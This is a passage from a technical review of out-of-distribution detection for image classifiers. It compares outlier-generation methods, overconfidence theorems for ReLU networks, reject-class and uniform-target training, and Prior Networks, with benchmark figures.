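On CIFAR-100, the GAN did worse than no outlier training and lowered the classifier's accuracy by about nine points. Lee and colleagues saw no such loss on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The figures for the GAN, VOS and NPOS are identical to those Du, Sun and colleagues published two years earlier, so they are not a replication. In this table, the GAN lowered the AUROC from 76.5 to 69.2, whereas it raised the AUROC slightly when Hendrycks and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100 with a different network. The GAN method clearly transfers badly between networks, but the size of the failure in this table is based on one set of runs.

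BOOD's improvement on CIFAR-100 is very large but varies by test collection. FPR95 was 0.2% on iSUN scenes, 2.1% on LSUN scenes and 5.4% on house numbers, but 40.6% on scenes from Places365. A later paper lists the LSUN images as the resized version, whose artefacts make them easy to detect. BOOD also has to shrink Stable Diffusion's pictures to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels, so a detector might learn traces of resizing that they share with the test images. The tests do not include CIFAR-10, a set of near outliers on which Outlier Exposure had made almost no progress.

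On ImageNet-100, BOOD's advantage over Dream-OOD was only 3.4 points. ReAct, a score computed after ordinary training, reached 41.2% without using any outliers. On photographs of textures, BOOD accepted 51.9% of outliers, compared with 9.0% for NPOS.

Liao and colleagues also tested parts of BOOD separately on CIFAR-100. Decoding the selected embeddings without moving them gave an FPR95 of 99.6% and an AUROC of 7.8, so the detector usually ranked outliers as more normal than real test images. The decoded images presumably still showed the training classes, but the loss treated them as outliers. Starting from randomly chosen embeddings and moving them across the boundary gave an FPR95 of 44.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full method. Both versions end just past a class boundary, so the final position alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps embeddings that start close to a boundary keep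 more of the appearance of real data when they cross it.

#### Which boundary?

The term "boundary samples" refers to different things in BOOD and in the method of Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues wanted samples at the edge of the data, whereas BOOD targets the decision boundary between classes. In the two-box experiment, which has two clusters in the plane, the decision boundary would run between the clusters, so samples along it would leave the outer sides of both clusters uncovered.

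With 100 classes this matters less, because most classes have neighbours in many directions. But an image on a decision boundary can also be a good example of one of the classes. A small truck that looks like a car is in-distribution, and treating it as an outlier would teach the detector to reject useful inputs. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that classifier errors in step 4 can also produce poor outliers.

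#### What the diffusion model contributes

Lee and colleagues trained their GAN only on the classifier's own training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on 5 billion captioned web images, so Dream-OOD and BOOD use far more outside data than Outlier Exposure does, even though users don't have to collect any of it. Their results therefore can't show that a better boundary rule alone would have fixed the original method. VOS and NPOS are a fairer comparison when trained without CLIP. On CIFAR-100, NPOS trained without CLIP reduced FPR95 from 80.2% to 46.7%, so large improvements are possible without outside images.

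The dependence also limits where these methods apply. Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may perform poorly on data very different from Stable Diffusion's training images. Medical scans could be one example.

### Successors in 2026

Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, criticise both earlier rules for choosing embeddings. A point in a sparse region may be meaningless, and a point that crosses a decision boundary may simply have become an example of another class. Their method, SBOG, scores an embedding z by

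E(z) = −ε · ln( average of exp(−d(z, zᵢ)/ε) over the training embeddings zᵢ ),

where d is a distance and ε controls how quickly the influence of a training example fades with distance. The score is high when few training examples are nearby. SBOG adds noise to the highest-scoring training embeddings and discards any result that scores too low or no longer resembles its original class name. It then gives the highest-scoring candidate to Stable Diffusion. This brings the search back towards the edge of the data, as Lee and colleagues intended.

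SBOG's average FPR95 was 12.4% on CIFAR-100, slightly worse than BOOD's 10.7%. On ImageNet-100 it was 15.3%, less than half of BOOD's 35.4%, and a version with a modified encoder reached 14.8%. GOOD, another recent method, had 17.7%. These results suggest that good outliers don't need to cross a decision boundary. However, the comparison is indirect because Sun and Liu found no official public code for BOOD or GOOD. They repeated the published figures without reproducing them and left both methods out of their ranking.

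Settings may also need adjusting for each new problem. Liao and colleagues concede that BOOD can be difficult to tune, and *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) re-tuned recent diffusion-based methods for every dataset in its experiments.

*Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) describes a method that changes the diffusion process itself, altering the denoising steps so that the finished images have lower likelihoods than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the images had lower likelihoods but still looked like the training data. Such images might be useful for testing a classifier on rare cases, but they would be risky as training outliers. An unusual picture of a cat has a low likelihood but still shows a cat, so training on it with a uniform target would make the classifier less confident in the correct label.

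## Does low confidence spread beyond the boundary?

Every generator described so far samples only a small part of the space of outliers, but Lee and colleagues expected low confidence to spread to the rest. Their two-box experiment showed this in one two-dimensional example. A theorem from the following year implies that, in the most common kind of network, low confidence almost never continues indefinitely as inputs move away from the training data.

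### Piecewise affine networks

Most image classifiers of the period, including VGGNet, use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given input, some units are on (positive output) and the rest are off (zero output). As long as that pattern stays the same, every layer multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so each logit is a constant plus a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values (an affine function of the input).

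A large enough change to the input switches some unit on or off, and the network then computes a different affine function. The switching points divide the input space into regions with flat sides. Each region is convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. There are finitely many regions because a finite number of units has finitely many on-off patterns. All this also holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling. The outermost regions extend to infinity, and the theorem is about how the network behaves there.

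### The theorem and its proof

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks can become arbitrarily confident far from the data. In each linear region of the network, the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row for each class. If no region's matrix has two identical rows, then for almost every input x there is a class k whose predicted probability at αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

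The proof follows the inputs αx outwards as α grows.

1. **The ray settles in one region.** Since the regions are convex, a ray that leaves one can never return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. **One logit grows fastest.** In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. Two classes grow at the same rate only if (v_k − v_j) · x = 0. Because the rows differ, this holds only for a set of inputs with zero volume. For all others, a single class has the largest growth rate.
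3. **The gap grows without limit.** The difference between that class's logit and any other is a constant plus a positive multiple of α. The class's softmax probability is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), summed over the other classes, so it tends to 1.

Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays the result, because the gap between them still grows without limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it also covers a network trained with the uniform target, provided the condition on the rows holds.

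Hein and colleagues call that condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. But a classifier that gave uniform predictions throughout an outer region would violate it, because all its rows there would be identical. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the outcome Lee and colleagues hoped for.

Such networks exist. With one input x and two classes, let the gap between the logits be

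max(0, x + 1) − 2 · max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

The gap rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It stays at 0 after that because the slopes 1, −2 and 1 add up to 0. If training made the last weight 1.01 instead of 1, the gap beyond x = 1 would be 0.01(x − 1), and the confidence would reach 0.95 at x = 301. Vernekar and colleagues therefore accept that a network can have low confidence everywhere outside the data, but think that training is unlikely to find one.

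### What a boundary sample leaves open

Suppose a two-class classifier has a logit gap of 0.1(x − 20) and there is a boundary sample at x = 20. The gap there is zero, so the prediction is uniform and the outlier term of the loss is zero. Confidence still rises to 0.95 at x = 50 and 0.99995 at x = 120, because the loss at the boundary sample constrains the gap's value there but not its slope.

The same line also fits labelled data. If the second class lies around x = −30, the gap there is −5 and the network gives that class a probability of 0.99. Further out, the network's confidence falls to one half at the boundary sample, then rises again in favour of the first class. To keep the prediction uniform, the network would have to flatten the line exactly where the outliers are.

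A second outlier at x = 25 would help, since the confidence there is 0.62 and the loss would push the slope down. In one dimension, two outliers in the same region are enough to determine a straight line. For images with 3,072 pixel values, the logit gap has 3,073 coefficients in each region, so forcing it to zero would take 3,073 well-placed outliers per region. Any small error left over would still grow with distance.

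### Two experiments with opposite results

Vernekar and colleagues tested the assumption in two dimensions. They drew two classes from round Gaussian clusters centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and counted any point more than three standard deviations from both centres as an outlier. The network had two hidden layers of 500 ReLUs, as in the two-box experiment. They trained it on outliers close to the clusters and tested it on outliers spread over the square with coordinates between −50 and 50.

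The classifier with the uniform target was highly confident on many of the distant outliers. A second classifier, trained on the same outliers with a reject class, assigned the distant ones to that class. When the training outliers came from the whole square, both methods worked. Changing the number of hidden units or input dimensions gave similar results. Replacing the ReLUs with sigmoid units did too, although fewer distant outliers received high confidence. A sigmoid unit's output has an upper limit, so it can't keep growing with distance.

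The one-dimensional example suggests why the reject class did better. Its logit must rise above the others between the data and the outliers, and if that trend continues, the network becomes more certain that distant inputs are outliers. With a uniform target, the logits become equal at the outliers, and if the trend continues, they separate again farther out and the network becomes confident in one of the classes. Vernekar and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the outer regions, but they could not prove that training always makes the reject class the most probable one there.

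Lee and colleagues had found low confidence throughout the same large square, using the same kind of network. The most likely reason the results differ is where the training outliers lay. Lee and colleagues drew theirs from all over a square 40 units wide, whereas Vernekar and colleagues kept theirs close to the clusters. A wide band of outliers controls the slope of the logit gap better than a narrow one. Suppose an error left by training makes the logit gap change by 0.1 from the inner side of the band to the outer side. If the band is 1 unit wide, the slope is 0.1, and confidence 30 units farther out is about 0.95. If the band is 10 units wide, the slope is 0.01, and confidence at that distance is only about 0.57.

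Chance may also have played a part, since both groups present plots rather than averages over many runs, although Vernekar and colleagues did vary the network. If the width of the band is the explanation, the two-box experiment supports sampling a wide area around the data, which is feasible in two dimensions, more than it supports sampling a thin edge.

### Inputs outside the range of an image

The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Image pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. A network could have low confidence throughout the box of possible images and become confident only outside it.

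To see how far out the effect starts, they multiplied images of uniform noise by increasing factors until each network was 99.9% confident. For conventionally trained networks, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. They then clipped the pixel values back to between 0 and 1, which made the images valid again. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images, depending on the dataset, still received a confidence above 95%. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, so the result is a nearly white picture with scattered specks.

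Training on real outliers does not remove the effect outside the box. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure. Its mean confidence was 11% on house numbers and 10% on LSUN scenes, close to the minimum, but 99% on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) reports ten similar tests, which either multiplied noise by 10,000 or moved it a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, networks trained from scratch with Outlier Exposure accepted at least 85% of these outliers in nine tests and 57% in the other.

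A reject class was unpredictable in the same tests. On CIFAR-10 with multiplied noise, it accepted an average of 20% of outliers (± 20 points) over five runs, which would result if four runs rejected everything and one accepted everything. On MNIST, it rejected all the multiplied noise but accepted nearly all the noise moved in random directions. Its success in two dimensions therefore doesn't carry over reliably to larger networks.

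### Noise and worst-case noise

Hein and colleagues tried to lower confidence within the box of valid images by training on noise. In their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of every training batch consists of noise images. They made these by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. The added loss on these images is the logarithm of the highest class probability, which is lowest when the prediction is uniform.

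The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the image on which the classifier is most confident. The search can change each pixel value by up to 0.3 and takes 40 small steps in the direction that raises confidence. The classifier then trains on the resulting image. For testing, Hein and colleagues used a stronger search with 200 steps. The table gives mean confidence in percent. The lowest possible value is 10 with ten classes and 1 with CIFAR-100.

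| Training data | Noise: ordinary | Noise: CEDA | Noise: ACET | Worst-case noise: ordinary | Worst-case noise: CEDA | Worst-case noise: ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| SVHN | 72.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 1.3 |

CEDA learned to be uncertain on its training noise perfectly, yet on three of the four datasets a search found nearly certain predictions a short distance away. This is stronger evidence than the theorem against the idea that low confidence spreads, because it doesn't depend on going to infinity. But the search picks out the worst case among an enormous number of nearby images. Low confidence may well spread to most inputs around a training outlier, if not all, and that could be enough for ordinary detection.

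ACET closed most of these gaps without reducing accuracy much, but the effect described by the theorem still occurred, usually at a larger scaling factor. The median factor by which noise images had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, and to 3 × 10^15 on MNIST. It stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After clipping, half of the noise images still received a confidence above 95% from the SVHN network, compared with 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and none for MNIST or CIFAR-100.

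Low confidence on noise also did not always extend to photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 76% with all three kinds of training, and its confidence on classroom scenes stayed between 73% and 75%, but its confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 33% with CEDA and 26% with ACET. The SVHN classifier benefited more. Its confidence on classroom scenes fell from 72% to 36% with CEDA and 15% with ACET.

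### Boundary samples tested on noise

Meinke and Hein tested the original method more directly. They used Lee and colleagues' code to train a VGG network alongside the GAN, and measured how well its confidence separated in-distribution images from uniform noise, which lies far from the boundary samples. The AUROC was 100 on SVHN and CIFAR-100 and 99.9 on MNIST, better than that of a conventionally trained network in each case. It was worse than the conventional network's on Fashion-MNIST (93.2 versus 96.9) and CIFAR-10 (73.0 versus 96.8).

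Those conventional networks were mostly ResNets, while the GAN method used a VGG network because Meinke and Hein could not get it to train a ResNet with acceptable accuracy. Part of the CIFAR-10 difference may come from the weaker VGG network, which had an error rate of 11.7%, compared with 5.6% for the conventional network.

They then searched near each of 200 noise images for inputs that the classifier labeled with high confidence. A search succeeded if it found an input whose confidence was above the classifier's median on in-distribution test images.

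| Training data | Ordinary training | GAN of Lee and colleagues | Outlier Exposure | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 43.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 89.5% | 100% | 3.5% |

On SVHN, low confidence extended to the noise, and the search found no high-confidence exceptions. No other row supports the assumption as well, and on CIFAR-10 the search always succeeded. Outlier Exposure failed every time even though it trains on much more varied outliers, so the GAN method compares well with it here. ACET trains on the results of such searches, so the search's low success rates against it are not evidence that low confidence spreads by itself.

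### Models with a guarantee

Radial basis function networks, an older design, provably avoid high confidence far from the data without training on outliers. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all the logits approach zero, so the prediction becomes uniform. Hein and colleagues proved an explicit distance beyond which the prediction is nearly uniform, and called for neural networks with the same property.

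#### Density models

Meinke and Hein supplied one by attaching two density models to a ReLU classifier. One estimates the density of in-distribution data and the other that of outliers, each as a mixture of 100 Gaussians. The final prediction has the same form as the ideal classifier's under the confidence loss, r · S(k) + (1 − r)/K. Here S(k) is the network's softmax output, and r is the probability that the input is in-distribution, which the method computes from the two densities. Far from the data, S(k) may be close to 1 for some class, but the final prediction is still close to uniform if r is close to zero.

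The method makes every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution one, so the in-distribution density becomes negligible by comparison far from the data. Take two Gaussians with the same centre and widths of 1 and 2. At a distance of 4, their exponential factors are e^−8 and e^−2, so the narrow one's is about 400 times smaller, and the ratio of narrow to wide keeps falling with distance. Meinke and Hein proved that the prediction approaches uniform as the input moves away from the data, and gave a formula for how far away it must be for every class probability to stay below (1 + ε)/K.

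They also proved an upper limit on confidence for whole neighbourhoods, which no search can exceed. The table above uses neighbourhoods where their own model's confidence provably stays within 10% of the minimum. The model did only slightly worse on other measures. Its CIFAR-10 error rate was 5.8%, against 5.6% for ordinary training, and its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 94.2, compared with 95.3 for Outlier Exposure. The guarantee is of little use for near outliers such as CIFAR-100 images, because mixtures of Gaussians describe photographs crudely. Detecting these outliers still depends on training with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers.

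#### Uncertain weights

Kristiadi and colleagues left the trained network alone and replaced the fixed weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution centred on them. The spread of that distribution reflects how loosely the training data determines the weights. The classifier then averages its predictions over the distribution. With two classes, the average confidence is approximately

σ(|m| / √(1 + πs²/8)),

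where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z), m is the average logit gap and s is its standard deviation. Far away, m and s both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio settles at a constant and the confidence stays below 1.

In the earlier example, m is 0.1(x − 20). If s grows at the same rate, the confidence is 0.80 at x = 50 instead of 0.95, and 0.83 at x = 120 instead of 0.99995. It levels off at about 0.83, or at 0.58 if the standard deviation is five times as large. The guarantee rules out certainty but doesn't ensure a nearly uniform prediction, and Kristiadi and colleagues proved it only for two classes.

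With more classes, their tests on noise multiplied by 2,000 gave mixed results. Averaging predictions over a distribution of last-layer weights cut mean confidence from 99% to 17% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 6% on CIFAR-100, but on MNIST it stayed at 99.9%. They suspect that the weight distribution for MNIST was too narrow. Applied to the CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure, the method reduced confidence on the same noise from 99% to 25% and left it at 11% on real outliers. A uniform target for nearby outliers can therefore be combined with a Bayesian last layer for distant ones.

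The same group strengthened the guarantee in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). They added a term that makes the output variance grow with the cube of the distance instead of its square. The standard deviation then grows faster than the average gap, so the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation falls to zero and the model becomes maximally uncertain.

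#### A faster-growing reject class

Rashid and colleagues changed the formula for the reject class's logit. Ordinary logits are weighted sums of the network's last features, while the reject logit is a positively weighted sum of those features' squares. If the features grow in proportion to distance, the reject logit grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds all the others. In the ten tests at a distance of 10,000, the network rejected every outlier. The guarantee comes from the formula, so it doesn't require the training outliers to surround the data.

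### Normalisation layers and transformers

Many newer networks contain layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. This limits the size of the features, and therefore of the logits, however large the input is. Rashid and colleagues point out that such networks cannot become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Batch normalisation instead rescales features using averages from the training data, so a distant input can still produce features of any size.

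However, a classifier can still be highly confident when its logits are limited. With 512 normalised features, the feature vector is about 22.6 long. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 22.6, which gives a confidence within one billionth of 1.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied how such networks behave after training when they are infinitely wide and predict a number rather than a class. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average output, taken over random starting weights, grow without limit. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps that average within a fixed bound for every training set. In experiments with networks of ordinary width, those without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data in a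 straight line, while those with it soon levelled off.

Their bound depends on training as well as architecture. They also proved that no single bound holds for all weight settings that fit the training data equally well. If a classifier trained with a uniform target levelled off, its predictions would drift less beyond the boundary samples, but they could settle at high confidence as easily as at low confidence. Neither group tested levelling off together with a uniform target. Ziomek and colleagues worked on regression, and Rashid and colleagues used LeNet and a Wide ResNet in their experiments.

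Transformers usually apply layer normalisation just before their output layer, so their logits are bounded too. The 2025 proof also extends to networks with attention, the transformer's main component, if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. The theorem's idea of distance has little meaning for text, because the input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and cannot be scaled by a factor of 2,000. An unfamiliar text is an unusual combination of familiar tokens, and a bound on the logits does not determine how confident the classifier will be about it.

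## Uniform target, reject class or separate detector

A classifier can learn from training outliers in at least three ways. It can be trained to spread its probability evenly over the K known classes when given an outlier, or to assign every outlier to an added reject class, numbered K+1. It can also have a separate output that only estimates whether an input is in-distribution. All three methods can use the same outliers, whether real or generated.

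### Early evidence on the reject class

Lee and colleagues compared the uniform target with a reject class in an appendix. They trained VGGNet with real outliers and scored the reject-class network by one minus the probability of class K+1. The results are for a CIFAR-10 classifier, although the appendix text gives SVHN as the classifier's data. The table lists SVHN as the training outliers, and the 80.56% accuracy it reports matches their main CIFAR-10 result. The AUROCs below include those for plain cross-entropy, taken from the main results.

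| Test outliers | Cross-entropy | Uniform target | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (used in training) | 46.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.6 | 31.8 | 5.2 |
| LSUN | 40.7 | 34.8 | 5.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.2 | 14.1 | 0.1 |

Lee et al. concluded that a reject class can overfit to the outliers used in training. Their network with a reject class had an AUROC of 5.6 on LSUN, which means it nearly always rated a CIFAR-10 test image as more likely to be an outlier than an LSUN scene. But the network trained with the uniform target on the same house numbers also did badly on photographs.

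The comparison changed the score as well as the target. The uniform-target network's score was its highest class probability, while the reject-class network's score did not depend on how the probability outside the reject class was divided among the ten classes. The reject-class network would therefore score a scene as normal if it did not resemble a house number, even when the network could not classify it. The choice of score clearly affected the results, since ODIN raised the LSUN AUROC to 48.3 for the reject class and 73.1 for the uniform target.

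Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures for their similar finding about the reject class, but they do for a multilabel classifier. This classifier assigns each class its own yes-or-no probability, so all the probabilities can be low at once. With Outlier Exposure, its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 97.1, slightly below the softmax classifier's 97.8.

Vernekar and colleagues recommend a reject class when the training outliers closely surround the data, because in their two-dimensional test it also caught outliers much farther away. The reject class did badly in Lee and colleagues' comparison, which used house-number photographs as training outliers. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that this was because the GAN's samples did not follow the edge of the data. They are wrong that the comparison used GAN samples, but their explanation could still be right, because house numbers don't surround the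 CIFAR-10 data either.

### Three scores

Bitterwolf and colleagues explain much of this disagreement by separating the training target from the detection score. As before, let r be the probability that an input is in-distribution. Let m be the probability of its most likely class if it is. An ideal classifier with a reject class gives each known class k the probability r · p(k | x, in) and gives the reject class the remaining 1 − r. The uniform target instead divides that 1 − r evenly among the known classes. This leads to three scores:

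- **s1 = r**, which is one minus the probability of the reject class;
- **s2 = r · m**, the highest probability among the known classes when there is a reject class;
- **s3 = r · m + (1 − r)/K**, the confidence of a classifier trained with the uniform target.

The best score for detecting the training outliers is s1. Scores s2 and s3 also fall when the class is uncertain, which can help detect test outliers unlike those used in training. s3 exceeds s2 by only (1 − r)/K, which is at most 0.1 with ten classes and 0.001 with a thousand. This difference is largest for likely outliers, so s3 depends slightly more on class certainty than s2 does.

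The following inputs show where the scores disagree. Both tasks have ten classes.

| Input | r | m | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear truck, as likely to be an outlier as not | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Blurred animal, certainly in-distribution, cat or dog | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Common side of a one-euro coin from one of ten countries | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
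| Poker chip | 0.0 | any | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The blurred animal scores as more normal than the truck under s2 but less normal under s3. In the coin example, s3 gives the coin and the chip the same value, while s1 and s2 separate them, though s2 does so only narrowly. If the network gave a chip a 20% chance of being a coin, and the chip clearly resembled one country's design, it would have an s2 of 0.20 and outrank the real coin.

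A reject-class network's output is enough to compute all three scores. A uniform-target network provides only s3, because the uniform share is already mixed into its class probabilities. Liu and colleagues proposed training a classifier to separate the energy scores of data and outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also proved that such a classifier, if ideally trained, ranks inputs in the same order as s1.

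### A comparison under equal training

In each of five settings, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods with the same networks, schedules and outliers. Four settings paired CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with outliers from OpenImages (a large photograph collection) or 80 Million Tiny Images. The fifth used nine broad animal classes from ImageNet, with the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers. FPR95 is again the percentage of outliers accepted.

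Averaged over the five settings, FPR95 was 60.83% for an ordinary classifier, 19.53% for the uniform target, and 19.29%, 19.58% and 19.62% for a reject class with s1, s2 and s3, respectively. The differences between the uniform target and the reject class are too small to mean much. When Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the two OpenImages settings five times, the average FPR95 of the uniform-target and reject-class methods had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 2.2 points across runs.

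The overall averages hide large differences on particular outliers. The table shows FPR95 averaged over the five runs with OpenImages, and its last column is for a classifier with a separate in-or-out output.

| Training data | Test outliers | Uniform target | Reject class, s1 | Reject class, s2 | Separate output, s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 54.4 | 73.0 | 55.4 | 57.1 |
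| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 11.4 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of seven | 15.5 | 19.2 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.5 | 93.9 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 45.3 | 11.9 | 40.1 | 35.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six | 35.2 | 31.1 | 35.5 | 33.1 |

For the CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, switching from the uniform target to a reject class scored with s2 changed FPR95 by one point. Scoring the same reject-class network with s1 instead of s2 raised FPR95 by almost 18 points. On house numbers, s1 was much better than s2. Class certainty seems to help detect near outliers but makes detection worse when outliers are easy to recognise directly.

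How much worse s1 does on near outliers also depends on the training outliers. With 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR images, s1 missed 24.8% of CIFAR-100 images, slightly fewer than the uniform target's 26.1%. These outliers probably resembled CIFAR-100 closely enough for r alone to identify its images.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with house numbers as training outliers, the average AUROC over seven other datasets was 88.4 for the uniform target, 83.6 for the reject class with s1 and 89.6 with s2. On LSUN classrooms, the three figures were 91.7, 89.4 and 91.5, a much smaller gap than the earlier one between 34.8 and 5.6. The low average for s1 came mainly from uniform noise, where its AUROC was 58.3.

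The order was different at the usual threshold. On average, the reject class missed 54% of outliers with s1 and 63% with s2, while the uniform target missed 64%. Lee and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against the reject class itself. Their choice of score and their weaker network probably account for much of the gap.

### A separate detector

A detector can be separate from the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network without class labels to tell CIFAR-10 images from OpenImages photographs. It missed 23.5% of outliers on average, compared with 53.0% when an ordinary classifier's confidence was used to detect them. But its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was only 58.6, compared with 89.6 for the ordinary classifier, which was trained without outliers. Learning to tell cats from dogs apparently produces features that also help detect unfamiliar animals, and training a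 detector only to separate two photograph collections is less likely to produce them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues got better results by using one network for both tasks. Its first K outputs form an ordinary softmax classifier, and another output estimates r. The classifier and the estimator have separate losses and affect each other only through the shared features. With s2, this method had an average FPR95 of 18.35% over the five settings, the lowest in the comparison, again by only about a point.

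The shared network's class outputs can also detect outliers on their own. They are trained only with cross-entropy on labelled images, which does not directly lower confidence on outliers. Even so, using their confidence to detect outliers gave an average FPR95 of 34.9%, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training. Much of the benefit of training on outliers can therefore come from better features, without training the classifier to give uniform predictions. On CIFAR-100 with OpenImages, however, this benefit varied widely between runs.

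A separate output can also learn from unlabelled in-distribution images, which the uniform target can't use directly. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used labels for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the shared network had 86.7% accuracy and an FPR95 of 29.7% with s2. The uniform-target network, which trained on the labelled tenth alone, had 72.5% accuracy and an FPR95 of 86.4%. For an unknown application, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 with either a reject class or a separate output, but leave open whether s3 is fundamentally better in some situations.

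### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Detection benchmarks rarely test the coin problem, because most of their images clearly belong to one class. But the difference can matter in practice, since an ambiguous medical scan might call for a second opinion, whereas many scans of an unknown disease might call for new training data. Malinin and Gales objected in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) that methods like Lee and colleagues' confuse the two cases, because either can produce a flat prediction. The softened target that Wan and colleagues proposed in 2026 has the same limitation, since the output is still a single set of class probabilities.

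#### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales proposed a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The Dirichlet has one positive parameter per class, α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is the usual logit. Dividing the parameters by their sum gives the average prediction, which equals the softmax output. The sum determines how tightly the distribution clusters around that average.

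Suppose the classes are cat and dog. Parameters of 100 and 100 give an average prediction of one half each, and the probability of cat almost certainly lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Parameters of 1 and 1 give the same average, but every probability of cat from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The first pair suits a blurred image of an animal, and the second suits an unfamiliar object. The logits are 4.61 for both classes in the first case and 0 in the second, but softmax discards this difference in level. The logarithm of the parameter sum equals the energy score.

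The training loss is the KL divergence from a target Dirichlet to the network's output. For a labelled example, the target clusters tightly around the correct class. For an outlier, all the target's parameters equal 1, so every logit must be zero, whereas the uniform target only requires the logits to be equal.

Malinin and Gales first tested the method on three Gaussian classes in the plane. When the classes overlapped, the entropy of the average prediction, which measures how evenly that prediction spreads over the classes, was high both in the overlap and far from the data. Differential entropy, which measures the spread of the Dirichlet distribution itself, was low throughout the training region and high outside it.

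Malinin and Gales also added strong noise to MNIST digits during training and testing, with characters from the Omniglot collection as outliers. With entropy as the score, the noise lowered an ordinary network's AUROC from 98.8 to 58.4. With differential entropy, the Prior Network's AUROC fell only from 100.0 to 99.8. The ordinary network had not trained on outliers, so this does not directly compare the Prior Network with a network trained toward a uniform target. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are distinct, using differential entropy instead of confidence raised the Prior Network's AUROC against LSUN only from 94.4 to 94.6.

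Another of their scores, mutual information, failed badly on the noisy digits. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it should be high when the possible predictions disagree. Its AUROC was 22.3, so it usually ranked the digits as more unfamiliar than the outliers.

The order of the distributions in the divergence could explain this. Suppose an image is equally likely to be labelled cat or dog, with target parameters of (99, 1) or (1, 99). The Dirichlet that minimises the average loss has both parameters near 0.21, which puts most of its weight close to "certainly cat" and "certainly dog". Its mutual information is 0.46, higher than the 0.19 of the flat distribution used for outliers, but its differential entropy is lower, at −1.9 compared with 0, so differential entropy still ranks the two correctly.

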